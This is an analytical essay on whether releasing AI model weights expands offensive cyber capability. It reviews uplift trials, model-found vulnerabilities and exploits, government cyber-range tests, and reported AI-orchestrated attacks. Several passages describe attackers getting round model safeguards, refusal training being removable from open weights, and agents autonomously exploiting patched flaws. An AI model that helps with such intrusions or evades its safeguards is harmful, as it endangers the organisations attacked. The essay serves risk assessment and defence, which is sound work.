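They concluded that the agent had supplied much of the structure and execution that he "appeared to lack". That judgment of his skill is uncertain because it rests on his prompts and his blunders. An expert in a hurry may also write short prompts, and someone can be bad at hiding but good at breaking in. Nobody knows what the same man would have managed with Metasploit and a search engine, and without a count of the failures, it is hard to tell from 14 successes how reliable the models were.

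The case also doesn't show how common such attackers are. It became public only because he worked from somebody else's server, and a more careful beginner would have left nothing to find. The logs contain no evidence that he made any money, so the models may have enabled him to break into a company without enabling him to profit from it.

Anyone deciding whether to publish a model's weights will want to know if an open model would have done as well. OALABS thought less restrictive models such as Kimi could probably reproduce the attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) thought the man could now get the same level of automation from Qwen 3.6, which people can run on their own machines. Both are informed judgements that a developer could test.

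Other cases make it less likely that this one was a fluke. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In some of them, a politically motivated hacker and several criminals each kept up campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic estimates that a year earlier, such campaigns would have required many skilled operators. It selected these cases because they were notable and doesn't present them as typical, so they don't show how often this happens either.

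### What trials have measured

Controlled trials can supply the comparison that these cases lack. There are few of them, and the results age quickly.

An early study found almost no benefit from access to a model. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta recruited 62 of its employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff from other fields. They spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 405B as well. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports insignificant gains for both groups, even though everyone used the model second and practice should have inflated the results.

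The next trial, *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), found a large gain for novices on a narrower task, reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. The researchers gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs each and asked them to explain how to get at some protected data. Each participant had AI help with one program, chosen at random. The researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8 and divided the score by the minutes spent.

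With the models' help, novices averaged 0.07 points a minute instead of 0.04, a gain of about 98% before rounding. Their rate no longer differed significantly from the experts'. Experts gained little, and the models' false answers sometimes misled them, particularly about security flaws. The size of the novices' gain is somewhat uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives 0.06 instead of 0.04, apparently also for their average without help. The novices had two years of experience on average, so they weren't true beginners, and they used GPT-4o and other models of its generation.

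*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of complete attacks, which the American research institute RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. RAND recruited 157 people, some novices and some with technical training, and gave a randomly chosen half of them access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked steps. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

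Novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", because AI seems to have given people enough basic knowledge or motivation to get started. Half of those with AI access also met refusals, which slowed them down, and 40% of that group had to follow up at least three times. Someone using an open-weight model with its refusal training removed would not lose that time, so the trial may understate how much such a model would help.

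The trial was out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues tried the same challenges again using Claude Code and newer models, with April 2026 capabilities. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the original trial had failed the harder ones after up to eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process hung.

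Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. That is plausible, but they ran the agent themselves and didn't test novices. No defenders were watching the targets, and one model once saved time by building on what another had already done to the target.

The gap between the two RAND results probably comes from both better models and a change in how people used them. In the trial, participants used the models as chatbots, so they had to ask the right question, try the answer and report back what went wrong. The agent took over those steps.

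Tang and colleagues found evidence for the second cause at a 24-hour university hacking contest with 17 new challenges. They gave 41 participants an AI assistant and analysed 2,299 messages. Poor prompting often held people back more than the model's reasoning did. Experienced participants supplied plenty of technical detail, while novices tended to ask repeatedly, hoping for a usable answer. The researchers also ran agents on the same challenges without human help. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, at a cost of $96.32. These results suggest that the people using the AI often limited what it could do, though the study can't measure how much the assistant helped because it had no randomly chosen group without AI.

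Trials that pair a novice with a chatbot may therefore miss the effect that matters most for a release, because other people will build agents around the weights once they are public. A better trial would give novices the model inside a good agent and compare them with novices who had the best existing tools. None of the trials described here quite does this. One related study, Schachner's *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), followed only one undergraduate, who had no hacking experience.

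### Objections to the distinction

Metasploit also packaged expertise for people who lacked it, so the difference between it and an AI model is one of degree. A beginner could run an exploit that only a specialist could have written, and the paid edition even automatically selected which exploits to try. If a reliable module exists for an old flaw in a server, a beginner may do as well with Metasploit as with a model.

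A model's advantage over a released tool can still be large. Sperisen and colleagues point out that script kiddies could not exploit even known flaws until a more skilled programmer had prepared the code, whereas an agent can write and run it on demand. The model also has an advantage when the server differs from what a module's author expected, and after the break-in, when somebody has to decide what a stolen password might open. The Equifax attackers did the latter to get from one web portal to databases across the company.

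A second objection is that experts gain more from models than novices do, so skill still limits the damage. Cisco Talos's logs support this. The unskilled attackers in them built tools that technically worked but did little, and they couldn't improve them. One barely understood the program a model was writing to flood websites with traffic, and had to keep persuading the model to fix it. Skilled attackers built effective systems for breaking into networks, or steadily found new flaws to report or sell.

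The trials suggest the opposite, and a contest run by the training company Hack The Box helps explain why. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams in the November 2025 contest. Overall, teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of those without, but the ratio was only 1.69 among the top 5%. The speed advantage was larger at the top, where AI teams were about 4.1 times as fast, compared with 1.4 times overall. Teams chose whether to use AI, so part of the difference may reflect which teams made that choice.

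A fixed set of challenges leaves the best teams little room to solve more. The top human team solved all 36, so AI could only have made it faster. Real attackers have no such limit, and an expert who saves time can use it on another target or a harder one. A trial can therefore show novices gaining more even when experts gain more outside it. Both gains count as harm in a release decision. Helping novices adds attackers, while helping experts keeps the number roughly the same but lets each one do more. In the second case, the scarcity of skilled attackers still offers some protection, but less than before.

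The strongest argument for release is that defenders can use the same labour, and many of them need it badly. Irregular suggests that models could catch risky changes earlier, test systems continuously and help make secure settings the default. Anthropic, writing about hacking contests in which it entered Claude, notes that adding agents is arguably easier than finding more human experts. That would help a hospital with one overworked administrator more than a bank with a large security team. Uren reports that OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits have started Patch the Planet, a programme to improve the security of open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers.

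But defenders may find cheap labour harder to use than attackers do. An attacker whose agent fails against nine companies can still profit from the tenth, while an administrator has a serious problem if an agent breaks the patient-records system once. Somebody therefore has to check the agent's work and approve the changes, and understaffed organisations are short of people to do this. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warns in *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* that hospitals and schools may struggle to keep pace because they lack resources.

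None of the attack trials can show which side gains more, because they measured only attacks, as Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge about their own tests. Even if defenders do gain more, the case for publishing weights depends on those who can't use a hosted model, such as a hospital that can't send its data to an outside company or a researcher the developer refuses to serve.

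## Ask whether it finds flaws nobody knew of

When someone adds a module for a known flaw to Metasploit, the people who run the affected software learn that attackers can now exploit it easily. They can usually install an existing patch, as Equifax could have done. If the Struts flaw had been previously unknown, Equifax would have had no patch to install. It could have taken the portal offline or watched it more closely, but only if it had a reason to suspect that server.

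An exploit collection pushes owners to install patches that already exist. A tool that finds novel flaws doesn't, because those flaws have no patches yet. When a defender finds such a flaw, the software's maker hears about it and can start writing a patch, but when an attacker does, the maker may not learn of it until somebody notices an attack or finds the same flaw independently.

Published weights also give defenders less warning than a published exploit does. Everyone can see a Metasploit module, so a security company can write a detection signature for it. Only the person running a downloaded model sees the flaws it finds. A hospital administrator who hears of the release learns that strangers may now find flaws in the hospital's software, but not which flaws or in which program.

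### Fuzzing as a precedent

Fuzzers also find flaws nobody knew of, and people published them anyway. When fuzzers were first used at large scale, some people feared they would help attackers find flaws faster. They did, according to Anthropic's technical report *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), but fuzzing also became a routine part of securing software.

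Much of that defensive work happens in OSS-Fuzz, a service Google started in 2016. It runs fuzzers continuously on open-source projects and reports crashes privately to their maintainers. By the service's own count in May 2025, it had helped fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in about 1,000 projects. The count doesn't measure how many of these flaws attackers would have found or used, but defenders are using a published attack technique on a scale that few attackers could match.

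Google paid for the computing, and the maintainers saw the results first. Fuzzers running on the same program also tend to find many of the same flaws, so defenders who fuzz heavily can find many of them before an attacker with the same fuzzer does. Models differ from fuzzers in ways that affect how well this approach would work with them.

AI models differ from fuzzers partly in the kind of flaw they can find. A fuzzer only registers failures, so it misses errors that let a program run smoothly while doing the wrong thing, such as accepting a login it should reject. In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had used AI to build an exploit for such a flaw, which let them bypass the second login check in a popular administration tool. SiliconANGLE (2026) calls it the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working exploit for a novel flaw. The Next Web reports that the code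 looked correct to traditional scanners, but a built-in exception contradicted the rule it was supposed to enforce. A model can detect such a contradiction because it can compare what the code does with what its author apparently intended.

Models also find some crashes that fuzzers miss. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, even though researchers have fuzzed that video library heavily and written academic papers on how to do it.

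A model also needs less setup than AFL. Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave Mythos Preview a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. The agent read the code, looked for possible flaws, and ran the program to check them. The researchers assigned agents to different files, starting with those the model had rated most promising, and had a final agent discard trivial findings. They used the same setup for every program they discuss.

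Older tools still did part of the checking. The team mostly looked for memory errors, which let a program read or write data where it shouldn't, partly because a standard tool can reliably confirm them. The evidence is strongest for the flaws that are easiest to verify, so a model may raise more false alarms about faulty logic than about memory errors.

The largest difference is that AFL stops at a crash, while Mythos Preview can often work out whether the flaw is exploitable and write the exploit. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it in the evening for a flaw that would let them run code on another machine, and had a working exploit the next morning. The need for an expert to turn a flaw into an exploit therefore gives much less protection than it did with AFL.

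It is less clear whether defenders can find and fix all the flaws that a model would find for attackers. *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, an essay from the security-testing company TrustedSec, notes that one operator may find a serious flaw with a model while another runs the same model on the same code and finds nothing. If results vary that much, a maintainer who has run the model can't be confident of having found what an attacker will find. A developer could measure this before a release by running the model many times on the same program and counting how often separate runs find the same flaws.

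### Mythos Preview's discoveries

The most striking number in Anthropic's April 2026 report counts working exploits for flaws that were already known. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs code from web pages, and Mozilla had patched them all in the next version. Anthropic then tested whether models could turn these flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partway there 29 more times. The test shows how much easier it has become to turn a flaw into an exploit, but not whether Mythos Preview finds more flaws.

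Another test comes closer to measuring whether a model can discover unknown flaws. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 1,000 projects from the OSS-Fuzz collection, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 points where the code accepts input. It grades the worst crash from 1, a basic crash, to 5, where the attacker completely controls what the program does next. Two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each caused between 150 and 175 crashes at level 1, about 100 at level 2 and one at level 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at levels 1 and 2, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5.

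Minor crashes only about doubled, but complete takeovers rose from none to ten. All ten targets were fully patched and came from a collection of projects that defenders already fuzz, yet they still had exploitable weaknesses.

Carlini and colleagues also spent several weeks searching widely used software, and they report thousands of flaws that the model rated high or critical. Human experts reviewed 198 reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. At the time, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, so Anthropic couldn't responsibly publish most of the details, and outsiders could check only a few of the claims. The company did publish digital fingerprints of some unreleased reports so that it can later prove it already had them.

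The searches were cheap compared with expert labour. The oldest flaw was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. Anthropic found it in a series of about 1,000 runs that cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The FFmpeg search cost roughly $10,000.

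Some of these discoveries would be of limited use to an intruder. The OpenBSD flaw lets someone crash a machine remotely but not take it over. The researchers thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. The model failed to build a working exploit for another flaw, in software that keeps cloud customers' systems separate. But on FreeBSD, another operating system, it wrote an exploit that gave an outsider without an account full control of the machine. The security company AISLE later reproduced some of the findings with smaller models, which matters for judging what capabilities attackers already have.

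Anthropic takes fuzzing as a precedent and expects powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers will fix flaws before they ship the code. It also thinks attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI developers release models carelessly, which is why it first gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders. The history of fuzzing can support the long-run forecast, but it can't show how much harm would occur before then.

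### GPT-6 Astra on real systems

Designers plant a flaw in most hacking tests, so a model can assume there is something to find. FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges from Irregular, uses current commercial and open-source products, unmodified. Each challenge gives the model a goal that the testers can verify, with no planted flaw or intended route. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

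Astra's success rate was 63% on the challenges Irregular had graded Easy, up from 14% for Sol. Astra also did better on Medium (30%, up from 15%) and Hard (39%, up from 17%). Neither model solved any challenges in the top grade, Elite. The grades were predictions, and they are a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model, since Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Medium and Astra did clearly better.

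The 86 solutions can't be counted as 86 novel flaws, because some challenges allow the model to exploit a known flaw in a realistic configuration. Irregular reports "multiple" novel flaws without giving a number, and describes three. One was in a widely used open-source database and let an attacker who could reach the server run commands on it. That flaw was still present in the database's latest version. Another let an app with permission to read text messages on an up-to-date phone also alter or delete them.

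The third was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, the barrier that confines a web page's code. A real attacker would need a second flaw to get past it. This is a serious limit on the result, although OpenAI's researchers had already used an earlier OpenAI model to find two flaws in Chrome that an attacker could combine to escape its sandbox, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). Google has fixed both flaws.

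Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems if used offensively, but that its abilities didn't extend to fully hardened targets. In September 2026 OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. Under the framework's 2025 version, a model could reach this level if it found and exploited novel flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it devised and carried out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

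Irregular's results don't meet that description, so OpenAI presumably based the rating on other tests or on caution about what tests miss. Someone deciding on a release should treat the rating as OpenAI's judgement of the evidence, not as another measurement.

### GPT-6 Cyber in Firefox and Linux

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work, on November 5, 2026, and offered it to selected customers. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it the Critical rating too. OpenAI had used it to help find 81 high-severity Firefox flaws that nobody had known about, and a critical one in Brotli, a widely used data compression library. The model also showed that 30 known Firefox problems were more serious than people had thought, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). A better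 model can therefore make old flaws more dangerous as well as find new ones.

The largest search was in the kernel, or core, of Linux. *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes groups of agents working in sequence. The first group picked out promising parts of the code, and the second searched those parts for suspicious logic. A third group checked each suspected flaw on an isolated virtual machine. The last group tried to build exploits that worked against modern defences and drafted patches for people to review. The system reproduced 1,724 flaws and produced working exploits for 948.

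OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that this run cost $1.2 million in model usage. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, calculates that this is about $1,280 per exploited flaw. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), the agents used at least ten previously unknown exploitation techniques.

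People were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. If the share is the same among the 948 exploited flaws, about 630 of them were new. The overlap with known flaws is mildly encouraging for defenders because it suggests that people who search the same code often find the same flaws, as they do with fuzzers.

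The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced 166 exploits with the same research setup. If defenders had run Sol on Linux and fixed every flaw it could exploit, the next model could still have exploited at least 782 others. Defenders may be able to fix every flaw one model finds, but an attacker who gets a better model can find more. This makes it risky to publish the weights of a model that is better than the ones most defenders use.

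All 948 Linux exploits are for local privilege escalation, which means they turn limited access to a machine into full control of it. They're useful to someone who is already inside, or who rents space on a shared server, but they don't let a stranger in from the internet.

### Whether novel flaws are what attackers lack

Saxe doubts that more novel flaws would help attackers who can already break in at will. He argues that if a shortage of novel flaws had been holding attackers back, AI should have caused a sudden surge in intrusions, and it hadn't by June 2026. He accepts that many intrusions go unseen, but thinks a large increase would be hard to hide, because intruders who stay in a network long enough to accomplish anything are occasionally noticed.

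TrustedSec gives a reason he might be right. A flaw is useful only if the attacker can reach it, and many are behind a login, inside a private network or in a feature that hardly anyone switches on. A model doesn't remove those obstacles by finding more flaws behind them. The Linux exploits fit this argument well.

But TrustedSec also gives a counterexample. Adam Kues, a researcher at Searchlight Cyber, asked a group of four AI agents to find a way into a typical installation of WordPress, the software behind about half a billion websites. They found a flaw that gave an anonymous visitor full control, with no unusual settings or added components. WordPress is among the most closely examined programs in the world, and the work took Kues a weekend. The title of his account gives $500,000 as the price that exploit brokers pay for such a flaw. Some buyers apparently find novel flaws scarce enough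 to pay for, although they may be governments with unusual targets rather than ordinary criminals.

The best figures on what attackers have done come from Google, whose researchers examined disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) summarises their findings. Monthly disclosures roughly doubled during 2026, from 5,045 flaws in January to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit 127 flaws in 2025, about 10.6 a month, and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, about 17.6 a month. The monthly rate rose by roughly two thirds.

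Exploitation of novel flaws rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. If the totals include novel flaws, exploitation of known flaws rose from about 2.6 a month to 6.6, a little over half of the overall growth. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to study patches and public exploit code and quickly turn known flaws into attacks.

These numbers partly support Saxe. Attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, and disclosures grew faster than exploitation. When Microsoft published patches for 622 flaws in a single day that July, attackers had already exploited two of them (Ullrich, 2026, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026*). But an increase of two thirds is substantial, and Google counted distinct flaws, not victims. One flaw can let attackers into one company or thousands, so this count may not show whether breaches surged.

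A separate count appears to support him more directly. The security company VulnCheck attributed the discovery of 1,061 flaws to AI in the first half of 2026 and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that this roughly matches the rate for flaws in general. VulnCheck's overall rate is several times Google's, so the two companies must count differently.

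Both figures also leave out flaws that attackers find with a downloaded model, which is the case that matters most for a release. A flaw usually enters the public record with credit to AI because a defender found and reported it, and an attacker has no reason to report one. Most of the defenders' discoveries are missing too. Project Glasswing had reported more than 23,000 findings, but only 126 had become entries in the CVE list. VulnCheck measured how often attackers use flaws that defenders publish, not how often they would use flaws they had found themselves.

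Defenders' discoveries can still help attackers. Markovic describes a flaw that an AI research agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the public announcement, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

A more basic problem with Saxe's test is that the strongest models weren't freely available when he applied it. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, so we can't infer from the lack of a surge by June what attackers would do with an equivalent they could download. The restrictions may even have prevented a surge. At least one capable gang thought a novel flaw was worth having. The criminals who tried to exploit the login flaw in May were planning a mass campaign, though mistakes in their own code probably spoiled it.

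His argument is also about the typical organisation, which has so many known weaknesses that one more makes little difference. An organisation that patches promptly has closed most known flaws, so a novel one may be an attacker's only way in. Releasing a flaw-finding model could leave the average company about as exposed as before but seriously weaken the organisations that patch promptly, which probably include many of the banks, utilities and government agencies where a breach would do the most damage.

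### "Black October"

By late October 2026, some people were saying that the surge had come. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) uses the name "Black October" for a wave of reported cyber incidents that, along with AI-assisted discovery of flaws, had started a debate. The German technology blog Grams IT took nearly the opposite view in *Black October 2026* (2026), whose subtitle translates as "record for flaws, business as usual for attacks".

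The two descriptions may fit the same month, because the name combines disclosed flaws with reported attacks. Trade headlines such as eSecurity Planet's *AI-Fueled Attacks and Critical Flaws Escalate Cyber Risk* (2026) also combined the two. Disclosures had been rising quickly all year, so a record in October would not be surprising. Google's count of exploited flaws stops in August, so it doesn't cover October. The nearest solid evidence, from the months before, is that disclosures had doubled and exploitation had grown more slowly.

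Attributing any of this to AI is harder still. Google's researchers point out that the CVE list has no standard label for flaws that AI found, and that cloud companies often fix such flaws without adding them to the list. A label also wouldn't show how attackers used the flaw. An attack might be called "AI-fuelled" because AI found a flaw that a person then exploited by hand, or because an AI agent exploited a flaw that a person found years ago, so the term alone doesn't show whether new discoveries caused the damage.

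The October incidents would count against Saxe only if they included many break-ins through flaws that were novel when attackers first used them. If the intruders mostly used stolen passwords or known flaws, even a large wave of attacks would fit his claim that attackers never needed novel ones. The wave would then be evidence about cheap labour, because it would suggest that attackers were doing more of the work they already knew how to do.

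## Ask how many operations one person can run

One person could attack thousands of computers long before AI agents existed. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without help. It reached an estimated 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet. In 2016 a program called Mirai spread in a similar way through security cameras, home routers and other household devices, creating a botnet, a group of hijacked machines under one controller, of around 600,000 at its peak. One of Mirai's creators then published the code, and other people soon ran their own versions.

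So the premise that one user can do only limited harm was never true of every attack program. But each copy of a worm repeats the same few moves, so once defenders understand one copy, they know how to block the rest. Morris's worm had a handful of ways into a machine and failed wherever none of them worked. Mirai relied on a list of factory-set passwords, so it couldn't take over a camera whose owner had set a strong password. Neither program could search a company's network and work out which files were worth stealing.

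Agents can combine a worm's reach with an intruder's judgement. If someone uses a hundred agents to attack a hundred companies, each agent can take a different route, and a fix at one company may not protect the next. The number of such operations one person can run depends mainly on how long an agent can work without help and how much each attempt costs.

### How long an agent can work alone

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long each of a set of hacking exercises would take an expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI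 cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends.

The exact rate is uncertain. Only six of the exercises take an expert eight hours or more, and for most of the set AISI relied on experts' guesses of how long they take instead of timing anyone. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the exercises can no longer be used to measure its limit. The general direction is more certain. Leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0, and METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on software engineering, gets 4.2 months.

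Each of these exercises tests a narrow skill, whereas a real intruder has to link many steps together. AISI tests this ability in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack on a company, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", which the first version had failed to solve.

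Those networks were easy targets. The models started with network access, faced no defenders, and incurred no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, though many companies fit that description.

### "Zero Energy"

AISI then spent five months building a harder range with the security company SpecterOps. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate networks for office staff, system management and research, along with automated protection on its machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike in the earlier ranges, the designers planted no route for the model to find. The only guidance the models got was to take control of the research network.

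GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault ended the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run, although it might have done better with more time or different prompts.

Much of the coverage led with the fastest run, which took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this run was not typical. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, more than three times as much. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so the newer model cut the median cost by about 60%.

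Twelve successes in a row are impressive, but they don't prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all 12 attempts about one time in 20.

The test has several limits, and they don't all bias the result in the same direction. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Someone judging a hosted model should therefore discount the result, but testing without safeguards is roughly right for published weights, since users can remove the safeguards.

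The lack of human defenders matters more. Software protected the machines, but no security team watched for intruders, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped notice in a real company. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation, and that the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users.

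A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The result is good evidence about what a model can do once inside, but weak evidence about whether it can get in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

However, AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better agent software or a person steering the agent could all improve them. It also saw the models form hypotheses about the systems, run experiments and build their own tools, behaviour that none of its earlier ranges had produced. Mirai, by contrast, relied on a list of passwords. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI thinks this supports OpenAI's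 "Critical" rating for both models. Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra had found no success against fully hardened targets, so the two testers either used different thresholds or gave the model different opportunities to meet them.

### The human share of real operations

In September 2025 a group with probable links to China used Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to MITRE. It got into several of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November, describes "autonomous operations with human supervision". AI News reports that the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at four to six decision points per campaign. People also set up the agents, divided the work into tasks and got round Claude's safeguards.

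These percentages show roughly how many more operations a team can run with an agent. If the agent takes over 80% of the work and the rest takes people as long as before, the same team can run five times as many operations. At 90% it can run ten times as many, and at 99% a hundred times, so the last few percent add far more capacity than the first eighty. The estimate is rough because Anthropic counted tactical operations, not hours, and a single decision about which data to steal may take longer than a thousand automated requests.

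In November 2026 Google described what its analysts believe is the first attack to run from start to finish without human involvement. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from the Google Threat Intelligence Group, covers the system, which the group's researchers named "exploit_agent". It waits for software makers to publish patches, works out what each patch fixes, writes an exploit and launches it. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the operators spoke Russian and that the data on their server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites.

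Someone still had to build the system and pay for the models, but an attacker does that work once, however many websites the system attacks afterwards. Building it may not take long. CyberInsider describes an earlier Google finding that a criminal used a group of agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours.

Such systems seem to be spreading. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Most of the attackers' agent software was originally built to test defences. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach of the European Commission in October.

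Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC also said none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. This is close to what Saxe would predict, since he doubts that attackers need novel flaws. But it weakens the argument from precedent, because if attacks rose even though the techniques and weaknesses already existed, attackers had probably been short of the labour that agents then supplied.

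That inference has a gap, because the NCSC counted attacks that used AI, and that number would rise even if the same criminals had switched tools and attacked as often as before. Total break-ins over the same months would show whether attacks became more frequent.

### What a break-in costs

Suppose a criminal doesn't mind which company they break into, as long as it pays. The average cost of a successful break-in is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs $200 and works one time in ten, each success costs $2,000. A company is then worth attacking only if the criminal expects to make more than $2,000 from breaking in.

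The table applies this to four cases. The human's 20 hours are AISI's estimate for The Last Ones, and the $100 an hour is an assumption. The agents' costs are the medians from Zero Energy. All the success rates are assumptions. Those for the agents are far below what they achieved on the range, because real companies may have people watching.

| Attacker | Cost per attempt | Success rate (assumed) | Cost per success |
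|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled person | $2,000 (assumed wage) | 20% | $10,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $429 (measured) | 5% | $8,580 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 (measured) | 5% | $3,360 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, caught more often | $168 (measured) | 1% | $16,800 |

If a criminal could make $50,000 from one company, $9,000 from a second and $5,000 from a third, the skilled person would attack only the first. With GPT-6 Astra, the second becomes worthwhile, and with GPT-6.2 Astra, the third does too, even though the agent fails 19 times out of 20.

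In the last row, defenders stop 99 attempts in 100, so the agent costs more per break-in than the person, and the two smaller companies are safe again. With these figures, the agent is cheaper only if it succeeds more than about 1.7% of the time. The numbers are only illustrative, because the two ranges differ in difficulty and a proper expected cost would use the average instead of the median.

Cost per success also doesn't show how many companies one person can break into. The skilled person in the table needs two and a half working days per attempt, so they succeed about once every 12 or 13 working days. Someone who runs 100 agents at once (another assumption) could make about 156 attempts a day and get into seven or eight companies. That would cost around $26,000 a day, which is far more than most beginners have. A beginner with $1,000 could pay for about six attempts, with roughly a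 one-in-four chance that at least one succeeds. With agents, beginners are therefore limited by money instead of by a lack of skill, which money couldn't quickly fix.

### Small targets that nobody bothered with

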